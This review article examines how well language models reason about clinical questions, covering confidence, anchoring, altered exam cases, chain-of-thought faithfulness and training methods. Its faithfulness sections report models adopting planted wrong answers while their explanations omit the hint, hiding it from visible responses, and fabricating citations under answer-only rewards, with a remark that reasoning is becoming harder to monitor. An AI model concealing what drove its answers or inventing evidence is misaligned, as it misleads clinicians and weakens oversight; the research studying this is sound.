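A model that reports 60% confidence in every answer and gets six out of ten right is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help a physician find the four wrong answers. To do that, its confidence has to be higher when it is right. *Benchmarking the Confidence of Large Language Models in Answering Clinical Questions* (Omar et al., 2025) found that, across 12 models, average confidence was only 0.6 to 5.4 percentage points higher for right answers than for wrong ones. That gap is too small to help a physician much in deciding which answers to check.

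Later evidence is a little more encouraging. In work by Meincke, Terwiesch and Huchzermeier (2026), cited by Jiang and colleagues, models diagnosed simulated patients step by step, and their stated confidence gave some indication of their accuracy.

Physicians mostly express confidence in words, and a model can change the meaning of a record by dropping one. Du, Lu and Qu (2026), in *Possible or Definite?*, took 1,200 clinical documents and labelled 9,184 statements in them with one of five levels of uncertainty:

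- certainly absent ("no evidence of")
- probably present ("likely")
- possibly present ("cannot exclude")
- undetermined ("unclear")
- mentioned only as something to check ("rule out")

Three models then rewrote the documents, once as a handover summary for another clinician and once in plain language for the patient. Without special instructions, they kept the original level of uncertainty less than half the time and turned about two in five of the statements into definite ones. Telling them to preserve the uncertainty didn't fully prevent this. Such changes can affect a patient's care, because a clinician may order another scan for "possible pneumonia" but go straight to treatment for "pneumonia".

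Mistakes in the labels could explain only some of the models' failures. Du and colleagues produced the labels with a rule-based program, and reviewers found only 82% of a sample correct. Even if every mislabelled statement had counted against the models, that would explain fewer than a fifth of the cases, and the models failed in more than half. The choice of models is a better reason for caution, because Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Haiku 4.5 and gpt-oss-120b were not their developers' strongest.

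### When the record contains an earlier opinion

A summary that overstates a diagnosis may become the starting point for the next assessment, possibly by another model. In *Large language models exhibit unreliable updating of clinical judgment*, Zeng and Zhang (2026) studied how an earlier estimate affects a later one. They used the records of 2,000 intensive care patients, half of whom later needed a ventilator. At up to four points in each patient's first day, a model estimated the patient's chance of needing a ventilator within the next 24 hours. Most of the experiments used Qwen3-8B, a small open model.

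In one experiment, Zeng and Zhang altered only the new breathing measurements. The table gives the average change in the model's estimate, in percentage points.

| Strength of the new evidence | Patient getting worse | Patient getting better |
|---|---|---|
| Subtle | +16.4 | −11.7 |
| Moderate | +30.9 | −18.7 |
| Strong | +45.2 | −25.6 |

The estimates moved in the right direction in at least 97% of the worsening cases and 87% of the improving ones, and stronger evidence moved them further. They rose more in the worsening cases than they fell in the improving ones, possibly because they started low and had more room to rise. When Zeng and Zhang adjusted for this, the imbalance disappeared for subtle evidence but remained for moderate and strong evidence. A system with this bias would be slow to recognise that a patient was recovering.

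The model's estimate never changed in response to neutral information, and it stayed the same 97% of the time when the information was redundant. That looks much better than the models' performance on the irrelevant findings in McCoy. One likely reason is that exam writers choose red herrings that look important.

Zeng and Zhang then kept the measurements the same and changed only the earlier estimate in the prompt. Raising it from 10% to 90% raised the new estimate by an average of 26 points. Such a shift can be reasonable, because under Bayes' rule two people who start at 10% and 90% and then see uninformative evidence should stay 80 points apart. But an earlier estimate deserves weight only if it draws on information that the current record leaves out, and Zeng and Zhang had made these estimates up.

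When the model could see its previous estimate, its new one was further from the outcome in 46% of cases and closer in 30%. Zeng and Zhang found a similar pattern when the model predicted which patients would need drugs to support their blood pressure. Average error also rose in all eight models they tested, by 0.4 to 3.6 points. Warning Qwen3-8B that the earlier estimate might be wrong or out of date slightly increased its average error.

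These models were weak predictors, however. Qwen3-8B had a Brier score of 0.281 without its earlier estimates and 0.284 with them, so it would have done better by answering 50% for every patient. Zeng and Zhang do not establish whether models that predict well would have the same problem.

### Changing the question or the case

Altering a question that a model can already answer tests more directly whether it follows the evidence. *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Bedi et al., 2025) replaced the correct option in multiple-choice questions with "none of the other answers". The patient stayed the same, so a model that had worked out the diagnosis should have noticed that it was no longer among the options. All six models lost accuracy, by 9 to 38 percentage points, and the two reasoning models lost the least. Some of the loss may come from the format, because choosing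 "none" requires ruling out every other option.

*Limitations of Large Language Models in Clinical Problem-Solving Arising from Inflexible Reasoning* (Kim, Podlasek and colleagues, 2025) introduces M-ARC, a set of 100 questions that begin like ordinary exam questions and then break the pattern. In one, a patient takes blood thinners, which would normally raise concern about a bleed in the brain, but he has no brain because of an invented condition called Nobrain syndrome. GPT-4o still recommended reversing the blood thinners because of a possible bleed inside his skull. In another, a man who has always lived on a space station seems to be asleep and has low blood pressure. GPT-4o chose a powerful drug to raise it, but the right answer was to try waking him up.

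Five physicians averaged 66% on M-ARC, compared with 50% for Gemini 1.5 Pro and 48% for o1, the two best models. Kim and colleagues asked the models each question 15 times, changing the patient's age by a few days, and treated agreement between the answers as a measure of confidence. By that measure, even the best models were overconfident, because they often repeated the same wrong answer.

M-ARC is good evidence that these models could follow a familiar pattern and overlook an obvious fact. It doesn't show how often they would do so with real patients, because Kim and colleagues designed the questions to exploit this weakness. Another limitation is that the models date from December 2024.

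*MamaBench* (Adewuyi, Sotome and colleagues, 2026) used more realistic changes and newer models. Three clinicians wrote 217 pairs of cases about pregnancy, childbirth and children's illnesses, in the words a patient or parent might use. The second case in each pair differs from the first just enough to change the correct diagnosis. It might alter a symptom, its severity or timing, or a risk factor, or add another illness.

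The main measure, the bias trap rate, is how often a model gets the altered case wrong after getting the first case right. GPT-5.4 diagnosed 168 of the first cases correctly but missed the altered version of 43 of them, a rate of 25.6%.

| Model | First case right | Bias trap rate | Both cases right |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5 | 54.8% | 50.4% | 27.2% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 76.0% | 40.0% | 45.6% |
| Nemotron 120B | 72.4% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
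| GPT-5.4 | 77.4% | 25.6% | 57.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 82.0% | 25.8% | 60.8% |

Adewuyi and colleagues attribute the failures to diagnostic fixation, in which a model repeats the first case's diagnosis for the altered case. But the bias trap rate counts any wrong answer to the altered case, including a new one. Even a model with no fixation would get some of the altered cases wrong. GPT-5.4 missed 22.6% of the first cases, so a miss rate of 25.6% on the altered ones is not surprising.

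The detailed results for one version of GPT-4o make fixation look even less likely as the main cause. The model missed the altered case in 60 of the 167 pairs where it got the first case right, and in 18 of the 50 where it got the first case wrong. Both rates are 36%, so getting the first case right made no difference. The altered cases may simply have been harder, since this version got 77% of the first cases right and 64% of the altered ones. The share of pairs with both answers right is the more useful figure, because it doesn't depend on why the model failed.

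Some of the failures are preventable. Many medical systems search a library of guidelines and give the model the passages most similar to the case. The two cases in a pair are so alike that the search returns nearly the same passages for both. Adewuyi and colleagues' method instead lists the important findings and searches again for any that the passages don't cover. It also instructs the model to consider every finding and check that the diagnosis accounts for the key ones. With this method, Claude Sonnet 4.6's bias trap rate fell from 25.8% to 20.3%, and the model got both cases right in 65.0% of pairs. Adewuyi and colleagues wrote the instructions after studying 113 earlier failures, so the gain could be smaller on unfamiliar cases.

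### Do similar cases get similar reasoning?

A system that follows the evidence should also reason similarly about patients with similar problems. Experts are thought to do this by reusing what they know about a disease. Patel (2026), in *Clinical Reasoning Graphs*, looked for the same consistency in 750 explanations that five models wrote for 50 NEJM cases under three prompts.

GPT-5.4 converted each explanation into a diagram with findings and diagnoses as points. Lines between the points showed which findings supported a diagnosis, counted against it or distinguished it from another. Patel, a physician, checked 30 of the diagrams and found 98.4% of the lines correct. Patel then sorted the cases into related groups, mostly by organ system, and scored how similar the diagrams were from 0 to 1.

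Diagrams of related cases had an average similarity of 0.475, and diagrams of unrelated cases 0.472. None of the 15 combinations of model and prompt showed a reliable difference. Prompting the models to summarise the case and challenge their leading diagnosis led them to discuss distinguishing findings more, but did not increase consistency between related cases. Similarity was also unrelated to accuracy, at 0.488 for pairs of models that both got a case right and 0.484 for pairs that both got it wrong.

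This result is less damning than it sounds because the similarity score barely reflected medical content. About 89% of its value came from the form of the diagrams, such as how often a finding supported a diagnosis. Shared findings and diagnoses contributed about 0.3%. When Patel randomly shuffled the labels, so that the diagrams no longer made medical sense, the similarity was still 0.466.

Patel therefore also compared the content alone, by dividing the number of labels two diagrams shared by the number of distinct labels across the two. Related cases scored 0.0021 and unrelated ones 0.0006. The difference was statistically detectable, but both scores are close to zero and to what shuffled labels produce. The scores are low partly because the measure counts only exact matches, so "swollen calf" and "calf swelling" would count as different findings. But allowing for synonyms raised the overlap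 only slightly.

The content measure is also unreliable. When GPT-5.4 converted the same explanation twice, the two diagrams scored only 0.43 for content. When GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 each converted the same explanation, the score was 0.125. A measure that gives such low scores to two diagrams of the same explanation could easily miss similarities between different explanations. Patel presents the result as a failure to detect consistent reasoning, not as proof that the models lack it.

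The study also did not compare the models with physicians. The related cases were often only loosely similar. Two puzzling lung diseases, for example, may share few findings, and a good physician might reason about them quite differently. Until physicians explain the same 50 cases and their explanations go through the same process, nobody can tell whether 0.475 is low for an expert.

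## Does the written reasoning show how the answer was reached?

A model's written reasoning does not reliably show how it reached its answer. When researchers insert a wrong answer into a medical question, language models often adopt it and write an explanation that doesn't mention the insertion. This is good evidence that an explanation can omit the real cause of an answer. When researchers instead remove a finding or step that a model has cited, the answer usually stays the same, which suggests that the cited reason made no difference. This evidence is weaker, because a sound diagnosis often still holds after one of the reasons for it is removed.

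### Why reading the explanation isn't enough

A faithful explanation reflects how the model reached its answer, so it needn't be correct or convincing. If the model used the false rule about clots staying on one side of the body, then that rule was a faithful explanation. A correct account of how clots travel would be unfaithful if the model had only matched the case to one in its training data.

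Nobody can tell this from the text alone, so Jiang and colleagues conclude that measuring faithfulness requires an intervention. The researcher changes the question or the chain of thought and checks whether the model responds as its explanation implies. If the model used the same-side rule, moving the woman's chest pain to the right should make it less confident of a clot. If its confidence doesn't change, the rule didn't affect its answer.

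Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, break faithfulness down into four conditions:

- Causal relevance: altering a step can alter the answer.
- Causal dependence: the answer rests on the written steps, not on some other factor that they cover for.
- Completeness: the text leaves out no important cause.
- Soundness: the steps are good reasoning by the standards of the field.

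Soundness is better kept separate. Barez and colleagues concede that it isn't strictly required, because a model can reason badly and still report its reasoning accurately. The other three conditions are useful because different experiments test different ones. Planting a hint mainly tests completeness, and removing a step tests causal relevance.

Many developers of medical AI rely on chains of thought without such tests. Barez and colleagues classified 1,000 papers from 2024 and 2025 on chains of thought. Of the 35 on medicine, 14 relied on the chain as an account of the model's internal computation, for example to diagnose the model's errors or argue that it was safe.

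### Planting a wrong answer

Turpin and colleagues introduced this kind of test in 2023. In one version, which Barez and colleagues describe, they gave GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 prompts in which the right answer to every worked example was in the same position, such as option B. The models often chose that position for the new question, though their explanations never mentioned the pattern, and accuracy fell by as much as 36%.

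In *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026) applied the method to 100 questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. The trick with option B no longer worked, as ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro wrongly chose B at most 2% of the time. The researchers then added a single line stating that a particular wrong option was correct.

| Model | Accuracy without the hint | Accuracy with the wrong hint | Chose the hinted answer | Mentioned the hint |
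|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5 | 91% | 26% | 74% | almost never |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 89% | 20% | 80% | 51% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 87% | 13% | 85% | almost never |

The explanation is misleading because it presents the wrong diagnosis as though it came from the patient's findings, even if following the hint isn't absurd in itself, since a person who states the answer to an exam question may well know it. Claude chose the hinted answer about 80% of the time whether or not its explanation mentioned the hint.

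The models had only two to four sentences to explain their answers, so some of the omissions could reflect a lack of space. Linzmayer and Elhadad (2026), in *Untangling the Mechanisms of Misleading Context in Medical Question Answering*, looked separately at the long chain of thought and the shorter response that a user sees. To each of 8,627 questions, they added either an invented clinical fact that supported a wrong option or a bare assertion that the wrong option was right. The bare assertion was more effective. GPT-5.4 chose the wrong option 49% of the time after the assertion and 21% after the invented fact.

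When the prompt attributed the assertion to an authority, GPT-5.4 became 71 percentage points more likely to choose the wrong option, but when the prompt attributed it to the patient, the increase was only 4 points. The hint experiment by Afolabi and colleagues, in which the prompt gave the answer without naming a source, may therefore overstate how easily a patient's mistaken theory would sway a model. The experiment more closely resembles an error in the medical record. Linzmayer and Elhadad note that staff can copy a mistaken diagnosis from one note to the next until it reads as confirmed history.

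Linzmayer and Elhadad used an LLM judge to look for the false statements in the output for a subset of 1,153 questions. Depending on the model and the type of statement, they appeared in 81% to 98% of the chains of thought but in only 7% to 90% of the visible responses. The bare assertion, the most damaging type, was missing from 73% to 93% of responses. Much of the concealment therefore consists of leaving out of the response a statement that appears in the chain. Physicians would often need the full chain to see these statements, but the developers of the leading models withhold it.

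The difference affects how well the errors can be detected. Linzmayer and Elhadad asked another language model to identify decisions corrupted by a false statement, allowing a 5% false-alarm rate. With guidance on what to look for, it caught 78% of the corrupted decisions when reading one open model's reasoning chains. It never caught more than 32% when reading visible responses.

### Can an explanation be faithful without mentioning the hint?

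Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that an explanation that leaves out a hint is incomplete but not necessarily unfaithful. A language model computes in many parts of its network at once, so any readable account of the computation has to leave things out. Zaman and Srivastava tested this argument on non-medical questions, mostly with small models of 3 to 8 billion parameters (the numerical settings that training adjusts).

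In at least 80% of the cases where a hint changed the answer, the chain of thought didn't mention the hint. Zaman and Srivastava then replaced these chains with three dots, which changed more than 20% of the answers in many of the experiments and 60% in one. Some chains that count as unfaithful under a hint test were therefore helping to produce the answer.

They also argue that a model given more attempts will often mention the hint eventually. When a prompt attributed the hint to a Stanford professor, Google's Gemma 3 4B mentioned it in at least one of 16 attempts for almost 90% of questions. But a 13% chance of mentioning the hint on each attempt would be enough to produce a similar figure (1 − 0.87¹⁶ ≈ 89%), and a physician normally reads only one explanation. Extra attempts also made little difference when the hint was hidden in the formatting of the prompt.

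The best medical evidence for the objection comes from another experiment by Linzmayer and Elhadad. They took 40 chains in which a small model had reached the planted answer without mentioning the false statement. They cut each chain off at various points, added the beginning to the original question with the false statement removed, and had the model finish it 30 times. Any remaining pull towards the wrong answer therefore had to come from the partial chain. The wrong answer became as likely as not about a third of the way through the chain when the false statement had been an invented fact, and nearly three-quarters of the way through when it had been a bare assertion. The later rise is harder to interpret, because models may also commit to an answer late in ordinary chains, and the experiment had no ordinary chains for comparison.

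Zaman and Srivastava are right that a chain can pass on a hint's influence without mentioning the hint. The chain can therefore be part of the process that produced the answer without explaining that process. A physician who reads a list of findings that seem to support a diagnosis can't learn from it that a stray sentence in the record was the deciding factor.

### Removing a reason

Lanham and colleagues, also in 2023, tested a model's written reasoning by cutting it short, deleting steps or introducing mistakes, then checking whether the answer changed. Afolabi and colleagues ran a related test on medical questions, editing the question instead of the reasoning. They had each model support every step of its reasoning with a phrase quoted from the question, then blacked out one quoted phrase at a time and asked again. Only 10% to 12% of these removals changed the answer.

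Afolabi and colleagues also report that removing a phrase corrected wrong answers at a higher rate than it spoiled right ones, and they interpret this as a sign that the answers didn't depend on the cited reasons. Comparing the rates is misleading because the models had so few wrong answers to correct. ChatGPT-5 got 92 of the 100 questions right. Removing a phrase spoiled about 5% of those 92 answers and corrected about 31% of the other 8, or roughly five spoiled and two or three corrected. Accuracy fell for all three models, by 2 to 8 points, so on balance the cited findings helped.

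The low rate of changed answers could also arise because other details in a case support the same diagnosis, even if the model used the reasons it cited. In the example that Afolabi and colleagues print, a six-month-old boy has repeated bacterial infections, silver hair, and white blood cells that contain large pockets of microbes. The model correctly diagnoses Chediak-Higashi syndrome, a rare inherited immune disorder, and cites "recurrent bacterial infections" as one of its reasons. Blacking out that phrase removes almost no information, because the next sentence includes his several hospital stays for bacterial infections. Even without that sentence, the silver hair and the blood cells would point to the same disease.

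This redundancy objection applies to physicians too. A doctor who suspects a clot because the woman's leg is in plaster, her calf is swollen and she is suddenly breathless would probably still suspect one without the swollen calf, but the calf may still have contributed to the diagnosis. Language models may also have another kind of redundancy. Barez and colleagues describe evidence that when researchers block one internal route to an answer, another can take over. They also warn that a model would seldom write a chain with a missing step itself, so if removing a step changes the answer, the model may be reacting to the unusual text.

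Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity*, deleted one sentence at a time from a model's written reasoning and left the question unchanged. On medical questions, a deletion changed Claude Opus 4.6's answer less than 2% of the time, compared with 24% for OpenAI's o4-mini and 48% for the reasoning version of Grok-4. Their opening example is a 61-year-old man with kidney damage and mottled skin on his feet, two weeks after doctors passed a catheter into his heart. The model diagnoses cholesterol crystals blocking small arteries. It keeps that diagnosis when the researchers delete the step about his raised eosinophils, a type of white blood cell, and a good physician would probably keep it too.

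Redundancy also helps to explain why the same model's results can differ so much between tasks. On school mathematics problems, deleting a step changed o4-mini's answer 88% of the time. Each step in a calculation usually supplies a number that the next one needs, whereas the findings in a typical medical exam case overlap. The large difference between Claude and Grok-4 on medical questions is harder to explain. Claude may have written more steps, so that each deletion removed a smaller part of the argument, or its answers may really have depended less on what it wrote.

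Redundancy could explain the lowest rates in Basu and Chakraborty's study. If a chain contains two complete arguments for the same diagnosis, deleting any single step leaves one intact, so the answer need never change. Basu and Chakraborty reject this explanation because they mistakenly calculate that a model whose answer changes after only 0.1% of deletions would need at least 1,000 independent routes to the answer, which they consider implausible.

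A fairer test would remove all the overlapping reasons together. Afolabi and colleagues recommend this as a next step and accept that removing one at a time gives only a lower bound on how much the reasons matter.

### Do correct answers have less faithful explanations?

Bolla, Purkayastha and Nandi (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Reason*, asked six models 150 exam questions and had them list the clinical concepts behind each answer. They then removed each concept from the question and asked again. The answer changed 23.3% of the time overall, 21.2% when the original answer was correct and 39.8% when it was wrong. Bolla and colleagues suggest that models often reach correct answers by a shortcut and justify them afterwards.

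A simpler explanation is that models are less sure of their wrong answers. Suppose a model gives the same answer to a question in only six runs out of ten. If it answers again after a concept is removed, its answer will differ from the original about 40% of the time, even if that concept was irrelevant. Guessing would therefore produce a high faithfulness score. Consistent with this, the more consistently a model answered a question, the lower its faithfulness score (a correlation of −0.47). Scores were also lower on easy questions, which probably contain more overlapping clues.

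Bolla and colleagues collected figures that allow a rough check. They also reworded each question without changing its medical content, so the answer should stay the same.

| Model | Answer changed after removing a cited concept | Answer changed after harmless rewording |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 25% | 16% |
| GLM-4.7 | 28% | 30% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (32B version) | 33% | 14% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 13% | 14% |
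| MedGemma-27B | 23% | 10% |
| OpenBioLLM-8B | 28% | 51% |

For three of the six models, harmless rewording changed the answer at least as often as removing a concept the model had cited as a reason. The comparison is imperfect because rewording alters the whole question and removal only part of it, but it suggests that much of what the score measures is instability. For DeepSeek-R1 and MedGemma, removal had a clearly larger effect than rewording, so some of the concepts they cited probably did matter.

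The worked example has the same weakness. GPT-4o-mini diagnoses DiGeorge syndrome, a genetic disorder, in a newborn girl with a cleft palate and a heart defect. Bolla and colleagues count three of its five concepts as real causes because removing them changed the answer. One of the three is DiGeorge syndrome itself. That is the model's conclusion and doesn't appear in the printed case summary, so it is unclear what they removed. The model also changed its answer after one of the three harmless rewordings.

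They also found that pairs of models agreed on 81% of answers but shared only 8.8% of the concepts they cited. When a single model answered the same question repeatedly, its own lists of concepts overlapped by only 3% to 13%. Different wording for the same idea probably explains much of the low overlap in both cases, so the 8.8% figure may not mean that the models agreed for different reasons.

Research outside medicine doesn't support a general rule that correct answers have less faithful explanations. In *Reasoning in Two Dimensions*, Liu, Zhang and Lei (2026) used a different measure on mathematics and multi-step questions and found only weak or inconsistent links between faithfulness and correctness, so a correct answer isn't good evidence that its explanation is faithful or unfaithful. Less faithful reasoning chains went with more uncertainty in their tests, whereas Bolla and colleagues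 found the lowest faithfulness scores where models were most consistent.

### Changing the patient and watching the chain

*Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning* (Xu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) combines several of these methods in a study of 14 models and about 364,000 responses to multiple-choice medical questions. Its main test changes a clinical detail in the question and checks both the answer and the chain. The edits alter the patient's age or sex, turn a finding into its opposite ("reports fever" becomes "does not report fever"), or reverse a word for severity or duration.

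In one example, the question is which of four drugs (acetazolamide, dexamethasone, digoxin or diltiazem) prevents acute mountain sickness, the headache and nausea that climbers get when they ascend too fast. Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, correctly chooses acetazolamide. Xu and colleagues then change "acute" to "chronic". Chronic mountain sickness is a different illness, which develops in people who live at high altitude for years. In its new reasoning, the model still begins by defining mountain sickness as "also known as acute mountain sickness", discusses the treatment of that condition, and chooses acetazolamide again.

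Each edit has one of four outcomes. The table gives their shares across 10,615 edits and 11 open models.

| | Answer stays the same | Answer changes |
|---|---|---|
| New detail appears in the chain | 7.6% | 2.9% |
| New detail doesn't appear in the chain | 72.9% | 16.6% |

Xu and colleagues call the 72.9% the Chain-Decoupling Rate, the share of edits that neither appear in the chain nor change the answer. The edit to the mountain sickness question is one of them. They conclude that the visible chain is largely decorative, meaning that it doesn't drive the final answer.

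Although its meaning is less clear, the rate seems sound as a measurement. It came from a simple word search, and when a language model instead judged whether the chain used the new detail in any wording, the rate was 74.3%.

Keeping the original answer was usually reasonable. Two clinicians reviewed 197 of the edited questions, and for 98.5% of them both judged that the original answer still held or that the case was ambiguous. Acetazolamide, for example, is arguably still the best of the four drugs for the chronic illness. So the evidence against the models is what their reasoning chains left out, not the unchanged answers.

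An omission matters only if the detail should have been included. A concise, faithful explanation of which drug prevents altitude sickness could leave out a change in the patient's sex. To interpret the 72.9%, we would need to know how often the chains had included the original details. If a chain didn't mention that the patient was 40, we can infer little when it also omits the changed age of 85.

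The mountain sickness chain is more worrying because it contains the old word, which was no longer in the question. But the chain may still be faithful, because the model may have treated the question as the familiar one about acute mountain sickness, answered that, and written down just what it had done. The example is good evidence that the model overlooked a change in the question, as GPT-4o did with the patient who had no brain, but it does little to show that the chain misreports how the model reached its answer.

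A low rate isn't necessarily better. Meditron-7B had the lowest, at 25.6%, but mainly because in 52.5% of cases its answer changed without the new detail appearing in the chain. Its accuracy was 24%, about the same as guessing.

### Did the models need the chain at all?

Xu and colleagues also tested more directly whether the answer depends on the chain. In one test, they damaged the chain by cutting it in half, deleting a step, changing a number, adding an irrelevant remark or swapping two neighbouring steps, and then let the model continue from there. Accuracy changed by at most 1.6 percentage points in 11 of the 14 models. This supports their conclusion, though the model could still see the whole question and could have worked out the answer again. Some edits, such as swapping two steps, would also leave most arguments intact.

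They also asked nine of the models to answer without a chain. The median difference in accuracy was only 0.4 points, so most of these models could answer about as well without one. A chain can still affect the answer when a model writes one. Two models scored 11 to 12 points lower with a chain, which couldn't have happened if the text had no influence on their answers.

*Why Chain of Thought Fails in Clinical Text Understanding* reports the same pattern on a larger scale. Wu, Xie and colleagues (2025) tested 95 models on 87 tasks based on real clinical text in nine languages, such as classifying a record or extracting information from it. Asking for step-by-step reasoning lowered the average score of 82 of the models. GPT-4o lost 3.5 points, weaker models generally lost more, and the losses were greater where the chains were longer. In these tasks, the written steps seem to have influenced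 the answers and often made them worse.

Xu and colleagues describe "decorative" as a weaker criticism than "unfaithful", because a chain of reasoning that doesn't determine the answer might still correctly describe what does. It might also help a physician check the answer.

The result is also limited because Xu and colleagues calculated the Chain-Decoupling Rate only for models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, 11 in total. They also tested GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, but couldn't calculate the rate for them because they had stored only the letter of each answer. The result of under 2% for Claude Opus 4.6 shows that larger models don't automatically do better.

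Whether a model relies on its written reasoning may depend more on the question than on the model's size. Someone who knows which drug prevents altitude sickness doesn't need to reason about it, and neither does a model that has read the fact many times. Barez and colleagues discuss the view that on hard enough problems a model has to use its chain of thought as working memory, so the chain must be part of how it reaches the answer. o4-mini's results on mathematics fit this view, and so does an experiment by Basu and Chakraborty, who wrote film reviews with conflicting signals, such as terrible acting and a beautiful story. Deleting one reasoning step changed the verdict about 30% of the time for three models whose answers rarely depended on single steps in other tasks.

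If the same holds in medicine, chains should be most informative about difficult cases with conflicting evidence, where physicians need them most. Nobody has yet shown this. Jiang and colleagues describe the study by Afolabi and colleagues as the closest thing to a solution, but it is small and uses only multiple-choice questions. They call for a version for free-text cases and records that change over time.

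We also have less reason than before to expect that a model will have to write down its reasoning to solve hard problems. The UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that frontier models increasingly solve such problems without visible reasoning.

### Looking inside the model

In all of these experiments, researchers infer the process from changes in what the model writes, but researchers with access to a model's internal activity can examine it more directly. Barez and colleagues describe a study of how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. Inside the model, one set of features computed a rough sum of "something near 36" and "something near 60", while others calculated more exactly. When asked how it had found the answer, the model described the school method of adding column by column and carrying the one. The answer was correct and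 the method was valid, but the description left out part of what the model had done.

Tracing how a model reaches a diagnosis is far harder than tracing how it adds two numbers. The detailed methods take a lot of computation on large models, and those that take less give only a coarse picture. Hospitals and outside researchers usually can't examine the internal activity of commercial models. Anthropic can examine its own models, but Jack Lindsey wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026) that its tools for translating internal activity into text were not yet reliable enough to be a main safeguard.

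## Can a model be trained to reason in clinically valid steps?

Training can make a language model write reasoning that meets more clinical criteria, and it often makes the answers more accurate. Most of the evidence for better reasoning comes from AI judges, some of which apply the same criteria used in training. Clinicians confirmed an improvement for one method after reviewing responses to 50 cases without knowing which model had written each one. Researchers have mostly not tested whether the better steps produce the answers.

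Developers mainly train a model to reason in three ways. They have it imitate written examples, reward it for correct answers, or use process supervision, which rewards the quality of the steps as well as the answer. Many systems combine these methods. The models in these studies are small, mostly with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, so the results may not carry over to the much larger models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini.

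### Imitating written reasoning

Supervised fine-tuning uses cases that come with written reasoning and a diagnosis. Developers adjust the model's settings so that it gives a higher probability to each word of the example, given the case and the words before it. Training minimises

loss = −Σ log p(word | case, earlier words)

The training loss weights all words equally, so a mistake about the finding that determines the diagnosis adds no more to the loss than an equally improbable mistake in a minor phrase.

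Good examples of clinical reasoning are scarce because health records contain test results, diagnoses and treatments, but rarely the reasons for choosing one diagnosis over another. Liu, Shu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Scaling is Not All You Need* that having experts write out and check the reasoning is expensive. Published case reports are the main alternative, though physicians write them after they know the diagnosis. MedCaseReasoning, a public dataset, draws on such reports for more than 14,000 cases with rationales.

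Zhan, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *From Answers to Arguments*, fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B, a small model from Alibaba, on these rationales. The model's diagnoses scored 32.1 out of 100, against 31.7 after fine-tuning on the diagnoses alone, so the rationales barely improved accuracy. An AI judge scored its reasoning 60.8, below the original model's 65.5 when prompted for a structured argument. Much of this gap may reflect format, since the judge checked for the parts of a structured argument and the rationales didn't have that structure. Clinicians who graded responses to 50 cases scored the model fine-tuned on rationales slightly higher than the prompted one, 54.5 to 51.5.

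Most developers have a stronger model write the reasoning instead. In *MedCEG*, Mu, Gu and colleagues (2025) had Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro attempt each case up to four times and kept the first rationale that reached the correct answer. Liu and colleagues gave the stronger model both the question and the correct answer, and asked for concise reasoning connecting them.

Checking only the final answer misses false steps, such as the claim that clots stay on one side of the body. A model that is given the answer writes a justification for it, so a second model trained to imitate that text learns to justify answers rather than work them out. Mu and colleagues compared 1,000 of their Gemini-generated rationales with the published papers behind the cases and found that they included 82% of the key evidence. That result is reassuring about omissions, but the check didn't count any false statements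 that Gemini had added.

### Rewarding only the answer

Reinforcement learning can do without reference reasoning, because the model writes its own and a program scores the result. The most common version in these studies is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which researchers at DeepSeek introduced in 2024. The model writes several responses to the same case, and the program compares the reward for each one with the rest of the group:

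advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

The standard deviation measures how much the rewards vary. Training makes the words in responses with a positive advantage more likely and those in responses with a negative advantage less likely.

Suppose a model writes four responses about the woman with her leg in plaster, and each gets a score of 1 for the correct diagnosis or 0 for a wrong one.

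| Response | Diagnosis | Reasoning | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Pulmonary embolism | A clot formed in the immobile leg, made the calf swell, and travelled through the heart to the lungs, leaving her breathless | 1 | +1 |
| 2 | Pulmonary embolism | The swollen calf suggests a clot in the left leg, which travels to the left lung | 1 | +1 |
| 3 | Pneumonia | Chest pain and breathlessness suggest an infection | 0 | −1 |
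| 4 | Panic attack | The breathlessness came on suddenly | 0 | −1 |

The average reward and the standard deviation are both 0.5, so each correct response gets an advantage of (1 − 0.5)/0.5 = +1. Training therefore strengthens the false anatomy in response 2 as much as the correct anatomy in response 1. If all four responses had diagnosed a clot, every advantage would be 0 and the model would learn nothing from the case, no matter how bad some of the reasoning was.

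An answer-only reward can also make a model's use of evidence worse. Chen, Zhang and Cai (2026), in *MedAgent-R1*, trained Qwen2.5-7B to search guidelines, medical databases and research abstracts, then answer a question and cite what it had found. They counted a claim as fabricated if it had no citation or none that supported it. After imitation training, the model answered 69.6% of questions correctly and fabricated 16.5% of its claims. Answer-only reinforcement learning raised accuracy to 74.6%, but fabrication rose to 31.8%. The model may have remembered some of these claims correctly, but a physician couldn't have checked them against the sources.

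Chen and colleagues then gave credit for a correct answer only if every claim in the model's evidence summary had a citation that supported it. They also added smaller rewards, including one for how well the citations supported the claims. Fabrication fell to 4.7%, with accuracy at 75.1%. When they kept the smaller rewards but gave credit for any correct answer, fabrication was 12.8%. Two physicians checked 300 citations and found a similarly large gap between the answer-only model and the final one.

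Rewarding only correct answers doesn't always make a model's reasoning worse. Zhan and colleagues used GRPO to reward correct diagnoses in a model that had already learned to write structured arguments, and an AI judge's score for its reasoning rose from 70.8 to 73.1. Because the reward doesn't depend directly on the reasoning, the reasoning may improve if it helps the model find the answer, or get worse if the model can answer from memory and receives no extra reward for careful citation.

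There is also a good argument for keeping the reward simple. Liu and colleagues rewarded their Fleming-R1 models only for the correct answer and the required format, because a model may learn to exploit a more complicated reward. For example, an AI judge might give high marks to a persuasive but false explanation, whereas persuasiveness doesn't affect the score when answers are checked against a key.

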